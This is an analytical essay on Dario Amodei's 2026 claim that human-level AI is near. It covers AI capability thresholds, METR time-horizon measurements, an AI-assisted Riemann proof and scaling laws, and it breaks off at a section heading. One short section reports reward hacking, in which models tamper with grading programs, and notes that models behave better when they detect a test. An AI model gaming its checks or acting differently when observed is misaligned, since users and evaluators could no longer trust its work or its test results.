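# Dario Amodei's "tsunami on the horizon" claim about human-level AI

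## What Amodei said to Nikhil Kamath

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. In an interview with Nikhil Kamath released on 24 February 2026, he said that AI models were close to human-level intelligence and that society did not recognise it. He compared this to a tsunami that people can already see on the horizon but explain away as a trick of the light. The remark combines a forecast about AI with a judgement about the people who doubt it, and evidence for one is mostly not evidence for the other.

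### The interview

The interviewer, Nikhil Kamath, is an Indian investor who co-founded the stockbroker Zerodha and hosts the podcast *People by WTF*. According to his description of the episode, he and Amodei spoke in Bangalore, a centre of India's IT services industry and the city where Kamath grew up. Flecto's summary page, *The AI Tsunami is Here & Society Isn't Ready* (2026), gives the video's length as 1 hour 8 minutes.

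The recording very probably dates from Amodei's second visit to India, in February 2026. He had first come in October 2025, when Anthropic announced that it would open an office in Bengaluru. The office opened on 16 February (Anthropic, 2026), and Anthropic's programme for a developers' event in the city lists him as a speaker that day. Later that week he addressed the India AI Impact Summit, where he said he had spent several days meeting Indian builders and companies (Business Today, 2026).

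Amodei came to AI from biology. In the transcript published by The Singju Post (2026), he recalls a first degree in physics, a doctorate in biophysics and a growing despair that proteins were too complicated for people to understand. Early results suggested that neural networks might handle that complexity. He worked at Baidu and Google and then at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. A moderator at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) introduced him as OpenAI's former vice president of research, who had helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. By his own account, he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic with two convictions: that models improve enormously when developers scale them up, and that if such models were going to match the human brain, "we better get this right". He thought OpenAI's leaders were beginning to accept the first but doubted that they were serious about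 the second.

Kamath had read two of Amodei's essays. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what AI could do for health, prosperity and peace. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), published the month before the interview, sets out the dangers. Kamath saw a "180-degree shift" from optimism to scepticism and asked what had caused it. Amodei rejected the premise, saying that he had begun thinking about the second essay almost as soon as he finished the first and that it had just taken him a year to write. Kamath then asked whether his perspective had changed at all. In his answer, Amodei weighed positives against negatives, with the tsunami on one side.

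Amodei was encouraged by progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Researchers had found neurons that correspond to specific concepts, and circuits that keep track of rhymes in poetry. He was also encouraged by work on alignment, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, and by the use of written "constitutions" for that purpose. He said technical work on controlling AI had gone "maybe a little better than I expected" and awareness in society "maybe a little worse", which overall left him "about where I was a few years ago".

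Amodei had two complaints. The first was that there was no "wider recognition in society" of what was coming, which surprised him because models were, in his view, "so close" to matching human intelligence. He compared this to a tsunami near enough to see, with people "coming up with explanations" for why it isn't one. The second was that the public was not aware of the risks, "and therefore governments haven't acted to address them". He said some people even held, as an ideology, that development should go as fast as possible.

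Amodei ran together two separate points, one about how capable the models are about to become and one about how dangerous. A person can accept that human-level models are close and still think the danger is small. Plenty of people worry about AI without expecting it to match them at their jobs.

He had made both complaints before. In May 2025, he said of the coming effects on white-collar work, "I don't think this is on people's radar" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). Eleven days before the Kamath interview appeared, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the most surprising thing about the past three years had been the "lack of public recognition" of how far along the technology was (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). On policy, at least, his view later became less evenly balanced. He told Kamath that developers might occasionally need to slow down a bit,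 "probably temporarily". By September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) had quoted him as saying "We need to slow down", and Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, had criticised an essay in which he proposed that AI companies slow their most advanced research.

### How the wording hardened

Amodei never used the words "denial" or "pretending" in the interview, although many people know the remark as a claim that the public is "in denial" or is pretending that nothing is happening.

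The word "denial" appeared in coverage before the episode came out. A report on the advance teaser, which survives in TelecomLive's *Teaser for Nikhil Kamath's podcast has Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warning of AI tsunami*, describes him as warning that too many people are in denial about the scale of the disruption. In the quotation directly below, he says only that they are "coming up with these explanations". Kamath was no more careful in his own publicity. His description claims that society is "actively ignoring" the tsunami, and the title of his video moves the wave from the horizon to the shore. The headline of NDTV's *'An AI Tsunami Is Coming, And No One's Ready'* is presented as a quotation from Amodei, but he never said it, although the summary under it is fair. A wire story in the Free Press Journal's *'AI Tsunami' Is Coming; World Dangerously Underprepared* (2026) describes people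 as "still convincing themselves that it is not real".

The harshest version appeared on the technology site Futurism, where Landymore wrote in *Anthropic CEO Warns of "Tsunami" on Horizon* that, in Amodei's view, if you do not believe him you are "simply lying to yourself". At Fortune, Angelo (2026) wrote instead, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort…*, that many people "remain ignorant". Both articles also quote Amodei's own words, with trivial differences from the transcript.

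These paraphrases attribute different states of mind to people. Calling them ignorant implies that they have never taken in the news, while saying they are lying to themselves implies that they have, at some level, and are avoiding it. "Coming up with explanations" describes only what people do, and someone with an honest but mistaken theory does it too.

Amodei's image does invite the headlines' harsher reading. The wave in his comparison is real and in plain view, so any innocent explanation of it must be wrong, and "coming up with" slightly suggests making excuses. "Denial" is a defensible guess at what he meant, but it misreports what he said. It also fits poorly with his January essay, written a month earlier, in which he conceded that AI "may simply not advance anywhere near as fast as I imagine" and said of people who are sceptical of the risks that "there is some chance they are right".

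### How developers make a language model

The forecast in Amodei's remark depends on how these systems become capable. A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. In the first stage, pre-training, the developers run trillions of word fragments ("tokens") through the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. A score called the loss measures how inaccurate these predictions are. For one token, it is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The training program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this a very large number of times. The breadth of the text matters a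 good deal. Amodei told Patel that GPT-1, which learned largely from fiction, did not generalise well, whereas GPT-2, which learned from a wide scrape of the web, began to do things it had never seen. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, it would continue the pattern with a rough statistical fit.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An automatic check can often score mathematics and coding answers, while people may judge the answers to less clear-cut tasks. Amodei told Kamath that the data the model generates through this trial and error was becoming more important than fixed collections of text.

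Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes, measured in arithmetic operations. It requires chips, electricity and time. A larger model needs more compute for each token it processes, and more text means more tokens. Running the finished model also takes compute, so a company's supply of chips limits both how good a model it can train and how many copies it can run.

### The argument in six premises

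Amodei was talking, not writing a proof, and the pieces of his case lie scattered over the hour, between questions about careers, Indian IT firms and whether anyone should believe a company that professes good intentions. Put in order, they come to this:

1. The capability of AI models rises predictably with scale, meaning more compute, more data and larger models.
2. The rise will continue until models reach human level.
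3. It will do so soon.
4. Society does not recognise this.
5. The reasons that people give for doubting it are rationalisations.
6. For want of recognition, governments have not acted on the risks.

The fifth premise goes a little beyond what Amodei said. A milder version, that the doubters' reasons are merely mistaken, would add nothing to the first three premises, since anyone who denies a true forecast is mistaken. The stronger version makes the tsunami comparison a pointed criticism of the doubters.

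He argued for the first premise more than for any other. He likened training to a chemical reaction that needs its ingredients in proportion, and recalled seeing the first signs of the pattern with GPT-2 in 2019, when many people inside and outside OpenAI did not believe in it. He also said that five years earlier no computer could write a one-page essay in answer to a question, add a feature to a program on request, or say what is happening in a video. He relied on his own experience and examples and cited no measurements in the interview, though measurements exist.

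Amodei's support for the second premise was more general and came only at the very end, when Kamath asked what he knew that other people did not. He replied that he knew very little that was not public. Over the previous ten years, he said, he had repeatedly watched people dismiss a prospect because it "would be too weird", while "just extrapolating the simple curve" led to conclusions that almost no one believed. Arguing from a track record is respectable, but the record is his own, he told it from memory, and he mentioned no occasion on which such extrapolation had proved wrong.

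Amodei only asserted the third premise. He qualified "so close" with "in my view" and gave no date or definition of human intelligence, although his essays carefully define a more demanding standard that he calls powerful AI. He had been more definite with Patel, when he gave a 90% chance of reaching that standard within ten years and estimated that models would be able to do coding from end to end in one or two years.

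Amodei also stated the fourth premise as an impression, without a survey or an example. His closing remark about weirdness gives the fifth some support, since people do reject forecasts because the result would be strange or because nobody around them seems concerned. But this doesn't establish that these doubters do so. Amodei named no sceptic and answered no particular objection, so "trick of the light" is his only description of the arguments on the other side, good and bad. He made some of the good ones himself. He told Kamath that AI had become better than radiologists at reading scans, yet there were no fewer radiologists, and that when one part of a process speeds up, the slow parts limit the overall speed. Those are reasons to expect a capable model to have less effect, or a later one, than its test scores suggest, and he plainly did not regard them as excuses.

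The sixth premise depends on the word "therefore", and Amodei's own evidence weakens that inference. Earlier in the conversation he had praised SB 53, a Californian law that makes the largest AI companies disclose the safety and security tests they have run, so governments had done something, though much less than he wanted. He had also said that the US administration and the other AI companies opposed regulation, but a government can oppose regulation while understanding the risks. In the January essay he gave another cause for political inaction. He wrote that sensationalist voices had dominated discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024 and provoked a backlash, after which many political decisions were driven more by AI's opportunities than by its risks. If that is right, governments failed to act partly because they had heard the warning in a form that put them off.

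## What "human-level" means and how close the models are

How close the models are to human intelligence depends on which people one compares them with, and at what work. Amodei has carefully defined the level of AI that worries him most, which he calls "powerful AI". He used a looser phrase when speaking with Kamath, and it sets a lower standard.

### Powerful AI and the country of geniuses

Amodei set out the definition in *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024, and in January 2026 Amodei repeated it unchanged. He has in mind a model, probably similar in form to today's language models but possibly several models combined, with six properties:

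1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult codebases from scratch.
2. It has all the interfaces of a person working remotely, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access, and uses them more skilfully than the most capable people in the world.
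3. It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and do them by itself, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary.
4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each of which takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work separately on unrelated tasks or together, as people do.

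He summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A single model with the first four properties would be a brilliant remote colleague, and running many copies would make it a country. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in a day as ten million people, and five million copies at a hundred times human speed would do as much as 500 million. Amodei adds that waiting for the physical world or other software to respond might slow them down.

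The phrase "country of geniuses" comes up only once in the Kamath interview, in a discussion of which human skills will keep their value. In the transcript from The Singju Post, Kamath suspects that agents will one day handle most conversations and relationships. Amodei answers that in the long run AI may well be better than most people at basically everything, including robotics and "the human touch". He says this would go beyond the country of geniuses "because that's purely virtual". So he used the phrase to mark the limit of purely virtual AI, not to describe what he told Kamath was close.

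### Four thresholds

People use "human-level" for at least four different achievements, and models do not reach them all at once.

The most modest standard is matching an average person. In 2023 Amodei told Patel to expect, within three years, systems that would be hard to tell apart from a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation. When they spoke again in February 2026, Patel agreed that this had come true, but said he felt unsatisfied because he had assumed such a system could automate large parts of white-collar work.

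Another meaning of "human-level" is matching an expert at a task, such as fixing a fault in a program or reading a scan. Most benchmarks measure this kind of ability, since a task has a beginning, an end and usually a correct answer. Amodei's first property, exceeding the best people in most fields, is a much higher standard.

"Human-level" can also mean able to do a whole job, which includes working out what needs doing, dealing with other people and getting better at it over time. Amodei distinguished writing code from doing a programmer's whole job when he talked to Patel. In 2025 he had predicted that models would write 90% of the lines of code within three to six months, which he says did happen at Anthropic and some other places. Many people thought he meant that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. "Those things are worlds apart," he said. He described several stages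 between the two, such as models doing 90% and then 100% of an engineer's present tasks, including setting up computing clusters and writing memos.

A model can meet one of these thresholds without meeting a lower one. It may outdo every living expert on one problem and still fail at a job that a competent school-leaver learns in a few months.

The rival definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ along the same lines. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, means a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. Those include Einstein's, so he has suggested asking whether a system that knew only the physics of Einstein's time could come up with general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg starts lower, with a "minimal AGI" that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. He reserves "full AGI" for an agent that covers the whole range of human thought,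 including extraordinary feats.

Legg's minimal AGI therefore needs breadth but not brilliance. Amodei's powerful AI needs brilliance in most relevant fields, so it can have some gaps. Hassabis's AGI needs both breadth and brilliance. A model that proves famous theorems but can't reliably do some ordinary mental task would fail Legg's easier test while meeting part of Amodei's harder one. The claim that "AGI is near" therefore means very little unless the speaker defines AGI.

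### What Amodei meant by "human intelligence"

When Kamath asked him what intelligence was, Amodei described it as what is measured by translating a language, writing code or correctly answering questions about a story. By February 2026, models could do all of these at least as well as most people. If that had been his standard for human intelligence, he would have said models had reached it, not that they were "so close" to it.

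He must have meant something more demanding, though still well short of powerful AI, which would beat Nobel Prize winners, run as a million copies and think at ten times human speed. He told Patel that models had gone from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student and were beginning to do doctoral and professional work, and that they had gone further in programming. On that scale, "the level of human intelligence" would be roughly that of a capable professional across most kinds of mental work. This seems to me the most likely reading, but he left the meaning to his listeners, who could have pictured anything from a chatbot that passes for a person to the country of geniuses.

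Amodei did not think that the country of geniuses had arrived. On 13 February 2026, Patel described a view he sometimes heard, that models already had the abilities and only their slow spread through the economy hid this. "I don't believe we're basically at AGI," Amodei replied. If the country of geniuses existed, he said, everyone in the room would know it and "everyone in Washington would know it", though people in rural areas might not.

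This is in slight tension with the tsunami claim. Amodei told Patel that the lack of general recognition was a sign the geniuses had not arrived, but he complained to Kamath that people didn't recognize they were coming soon. These can both be true, since people can more easily explain away something that is approaching than something that is already here. But his answer to Patel does mean that ordinary people were right not to notice any geniuses in February 2026, because by his own account there were none.

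### Theorems, code and novels

By December 2026, models had met one of Amodei's examples of Nobel-level intelligence, proving unsolved theorems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics.

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for large enough s and can be extended to almost all complex numbers. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points, and Riemann conjectured that those other points all have real part exactly 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. A standard formula estimates the number of primes up to x, and the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error never exceeds some constant times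 √x · ln x. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the formula is off by at most about 1.1 million.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to verify a mathematical argument, rather than a conventional paper. A group of independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on the lines and announced the next day that every step was valid. A checker cannot tell whether the statement in Lean is Riemann's, so experts have to confirm that it is, as *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) pointed out on the day of the announcement. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, two bodies that support Lean and its library of mathematics,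 endorsed the proof of the classical conjecture the following day.

The same Friday, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Williams, it was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

The Riemann proof was a joint effort. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge recalls that he steered the search, starting in an easier setting and then moving to one where two ideas might combine. He says Claude made a key suggestion near the end of the proof, as one would hope a brilliant colleague would. This leaves open whether a model could have chosen the route without a first-rate mathematician to steer it, as a "country of geniuses" would have to.

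The 17 million lines are also a codebase, and Williams thinks it is probably larger than all the Lean code that people have ever written. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The project succeeded at producing a proof that a program could check, but failed at the writing, which only a reader could judge.

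Success at writing a novel, like success at writing a readable proof, is hard to verify. Amodei told Patel that his one bit of fundamental uncertainty, even over long periods, was about tasks of this kind. His examples were planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, and writing a novel.

### Working like a remote employee

Amodei's February evidence on skilful computer use was OSWorld, a benchmark that tests models on everyday tasks in ordinary desktop software. He recalled that Anthropic's models had scored about 15% when the company first released the ability to operate a screen, a year and a quarter earlier, and had since reached 65–70%. He thought poor reliability was still holding back real use and had to improve. Kamath's experience was similar. With no background in coding, he had connected Claude to his files, mail and calendar, and he was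 moving files on a remote machine by messaging an agent. But he had also struggled to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to work at all.

The definition requires models to be better at remote work than the most capable humans, and they still fell short of that in the autumn. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of capabilities, met the standard Epoch applies to its employees, which is lower than the one in the definition.

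Amodei's third property, long tasks done alone, has the most elaborate measurements. They come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Its researchers pay skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long the successful attempts take. They then run each model on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. In simple form the curve is

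P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a task takes a person, b determines how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of one half. A higher success rate needs shorter tasks. For 80%, (t/h)^b has to equal 1/4, so if b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of three hours.

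The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long the model works. A 50% success rate can include some tasks that the model always completes and others that it always fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

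At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. On 20 February, four days before Kamath released his episode, METR added Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5. Cotra gives its horizon as about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the improvement over Opus 4.5 could have been negligible or more than tenfold.

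METR had run short of hard tasks. In January it had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering that winter, describes even the newly enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models were solving most of it. In May METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

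In November METR published new measurements, using much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, that is eight times the figure for January, or three doublings in about ten months. In January Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only about a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40.

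However, multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor does not necessarily add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early growth in METR's curve somewhat less impressive. It affects the growth during 2026 much less, because Fithian found the straight-line assumption close to right outside that flat stretch.

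I think the larger reservation is about the kind of work METR tests. Its tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions, and can be scored by a program. The people who set the human times have no background on the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. It also expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

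Figures from AI companies also support this. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the size of the gap using data from OpenAI and Google. It puts the METR-style horizon of the best models available on 1 September at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own real work and 177 times Google's, which implies company figures of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

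A gap of that size would seriously undermine reading METR's chart as a measure of office work, but the comparison is fragile. The 26.7 hours is a conversion from Epoch's index, not a METR measurement. Naam also works at 80% reliability, and he discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible, but that objection is stronger than it looks. If 15% of the tasks employees hand over are impossible for anyone, a model has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. On the curve above, with b equal to 1, this shrinks its measured horizon to a quarter. If 19% are impossible, the horizon shrinks to a twentieth, even though the model hasn't changed. So I would trust the direction of Naam's result but not its size.

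Freelance work is another check, because a freelancer also starts without much background. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cited findings that AI was failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. That was before the autumn's models, and the same page discusses evidence that AI can go from almost never succeeding at a type of task to almost always succeeding within a few years. Still, METR had by then already estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, so a long horizon on clean tasks can evidently coexist with failure on nearly all paid projects.

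### Bodies, speed and copies

Under the definition, powerful AI only has to operate machines through a computer, so a model could qualify without being able to do a physical task such as folding a shirt. In February Amodei told Kamath that models "have not done a lot in the physical world" and that robotics was "a distinct thing from what's happening now with AI". The proofs and programming results of the following autumn came entirely from work on computers, so they don't show whether a model could run a laboratory.

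Whether models reach Amodei's "10–100x" human speed depends on the activity. A person reading 250 words a minute needs about 67 hours to read a million words. A model that reads them in ten minutes is 400 times as fast, well above Amodei's range. But METR finds that agents are typically only several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, which is below the range. Agents are faster partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up.

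The number of copies depends mainly on chips. Amodei's definition dates the computing clusters that could run millions of copies to about 2027, so that part was a projection in February 2026 and still was at the end of the year.

Copies were already working on unrelated tasks in February, when METR reported that many developers had several agents running at once. Cooperation is harder. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour. More copies can solve more of these one-hour problems. But in a single long task, such as fixing a complicated system, each repair may expose the next fault. More copies help with such a task only if they can divide it sensibly and keep track of one another's work.

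### Judgement and cheating

Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer, and models' strengths in late 2026 fit that. For its November update, METR also gave models some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff scored the designs and found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

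The gap is closing, though. METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It is unclear how a design can be above the bar and still be of no use to anyone, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

Patel had pressed Amodei on this in February. People are good at tasks both with and without checkable answers, so Amodei's emphasis on checking seemed to Patel to suggest doubt that the models really generalise. Amodei replied that he already saw substantial generalisation from the first kind of task to the second, and that this was why he was almost sure. If models did fall short, he said, it would be because they mastered everything verifiable but carried over only part of that ability to the rest. The November results could reflect that outcome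 or an earlier point on the way to full success.

METR's (2026) assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 shows the same division. METR judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit that text before METR signed it off. Anthropic would presumably welcome praise for its product, so METR's doubt about full automation is easier to take at face value than its praise, though Anthropic also has reasons not to alarm people.

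Cheating raises a different doubt about the "smart employee". Models sometimes score well without doing what the task's author wanted, for instance by tampering with the program that grades the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches its results for reward hacking with other models, with keywords and by hand. Several human reviewers then examine the suspicious runs and decide the scores. This makes METR's time horizons more trustworthy as measures of ability. But someone who gives a model a week's work usually has no such team, so they can't be sure the work is as complete as it looks.

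Tests can't easily measure how often this happens. METR's *Progress Report* points out that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result, so a low rate of cheating in a test might understate the rate outside tests.

### Patel's video editor

The most useful hard case in Amodei's February interviews is video editing. Patel's video editors learn over many months what his audience likes, what he likes and which trade-offs he prefers. He asked when a model would be able to learn on the job what a human editor knows after six months.

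Amodei thought the country of geniuses would manage it. It would have general control of a computer, so it could study Patel's earlier interviews, read what people wrote about them online, go through the history of edits, question Patel and his staff, and "from that, do the job."

Patel was not convinced that using a computer was the obstacle. He had spent years building small tools with language models for text-only jobs, such as picking the best clips from a transcript, and the models did perhaps "a seven-out-of-ten job". He still hired people because he could help them improve over time and had no comparable way to do that with a model.

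Amodei pointed to programming, where hardly anyone complains that the model hasn't worked at the company for a year. It reads the existing code and learns in minutes what might take a new engineer six months. Patel answered that programming is unusual because it has a codebase, which serves as an external memory for the whole project. Amodei replied that if reading the code is enough, then programming is a case where everything a person would learn on the job fits into the model's context window, the text it can take in at once.

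I think they disagreed about how much of an editor's knowledge is written down. An archive of edits records what Patel cut, but seldom why he cut it, what he considered and left alone, or the half-formed preferences he discovers only when an editor tries something he dislikes. If a good enough reader could reconstruct all this from the archive, a model with a long enough context window wouldn't need to learn on the job as humans do. But if some of the knowledge develops only through months of trial and correction, the model has to go through those months too, and keep what it learns.

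Amodei's figures suggest roughly how long the context window would have to be. He said a million tokens could amount to days of human learning. If a million tokens are worth a five-day week, six months of experience come to about 26 million. Patel mentioned 10 to 100 million, and objected that models are reported to get worse as contexts grow very long. Amodei called this an engineering problem, caused partly by training a model on short contexts and then running it on long ones. He also said Anthropic was working on models that keep learning after training, but that most of the progress toward powerful AI did not depend on it.

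The case tests the whole-job threshold, because a new editor may already be an expert at cutting video on the first morning, and the work doesn't require a Nobel laureate. After six months, Patel is paying for the editor's improvement. METR's time horizon can't measure this improvement, because the people who set its human times are all, in effect, new to the job. A model's horizon could rise from a week to a month without the model getting any better at working for Patel in particular.

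A fair trial would give a model and a newly hired editor the same archive and corrections for six months. Patel would choose between their edits in the first month and again in the last, without knowing which were the model's. If he preferred the model's edits in the first month and the new hire's in the last, the model would have started as the better editor but still couldn't replace the new hire, who would have improved more.

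## Scaling laws and why Amodei trusts them

When Kamath asked him to explain scaling laws "in very simple terms", Amodei compared training a model to starting a fire. A chemical reaction needs several ingredients and stops if one runs short, but if you combine them in proportion "you get your explosion". For AI, he said, the ingredients are data, compute and model size, and the product is intelligence.

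The published scaling laws relate those ingredients only to loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Concluding that lower loss means greater intelligence takes further steps, and those steps rest on a different kind of evidence.

### The power laws of 2020

Amodei is one of the authors of the paper that made scaling laws famous. At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of text and found that loss followed a power law in each ingredient:

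L ∝ N^−0.076  L ∝ D^−0.095  L ∝ C^−0.05

Here N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of tokens it learns from, and C is the compute. Each law holds only when the other two quantities are large enough not to limit performance. Some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude, and the network's depth or width made very little difference within a wide range.

This understandably impressed Amodei. Few engineering trends hold across a ten-millionfold change in scale, and even fewer do so almost regardless of design choices. Even so, he told Patel that when he first saw the pattern in 2019, he thought of it as "a 50/50 thing".

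The exponents are small, so the loss falls slowly. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A hundred times multiplies it by 0.79 and a thousand times by 0.71. Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times the compute. The other two laws give slightly larger gains, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview that covers this history, still puts the gain from doubling the model size or the data at only a few percent.

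Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that developers should use most of any additional compute to train bigger models. They estimated that the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, where C is compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers followed this advice for about two years, and GPT-3 was one result.

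### The 2022 formula and the missing ingredient

The advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a single formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite data. Compute, the other ingredient in Amodei's recipe, has no term of its own because model size and the amount of data determine it. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so C ≈ 6ND.

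Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, these values gave an optimal size of 40 billion weights, while the team's two other methods gave considerably larger sizes. The team trusted the other methods and built Chinchilla with 70 billion weights. Two years later, *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) reconstructed part of the original data, found that the published values fitted it badly, and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

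The correction matters mainly because the corrected exponents, α and β, are nearly equal. For a compute budget C, the best ratio of tokens to weights varies as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so if the exponents are equal, the ratio stays constant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) treats their near-equality as the main lesson of the work. Model and data should grow together, at about 20 tokens per weight, which corresponds to "in proportion" in Amodei's analogy.

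The formula also shows how a shortage of one ingredient limits the gains from adding another. If a developer has only 100 billion tokens, the corrected values give a data penalty of 0.20, however large the model is. A model with 10 billion weights then has a loss of 2.17. Making it ten times larger lowers the loss to 2.09, and another tenfold increase lowers it to 2.05. Even an infinitely large model would not get below 2.01.

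That trillion-weight model uses 100 times the compute of the first one. A developer who spent the same compute on a model ten times larger than the first, trained on ten times more text, would get a loss of 1.97, lower than the first developer could reach with any amount of compute. The exact figures depend on the text: with the constants that *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted to another collection of web pages, the floor is 2.07 and the balanced model reaches 2.03. So the analogy is good, except that a reaction stops when an ingredient runs out, whereas a model's improvement gradually diminishes.

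It is less clear how far beyond the measured range such a formula can be trusted. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the 2022 formula on the original team's own models. The formula described them well when it was fitted to all of them. When it was fitted only to the runs that used less compute, its predictions for the runs that used more got worse as the gap in compute widened. Amodei's argument depends on this kind of extrapolation to runs that use more compute.

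### Why steady progress needs exponential spending

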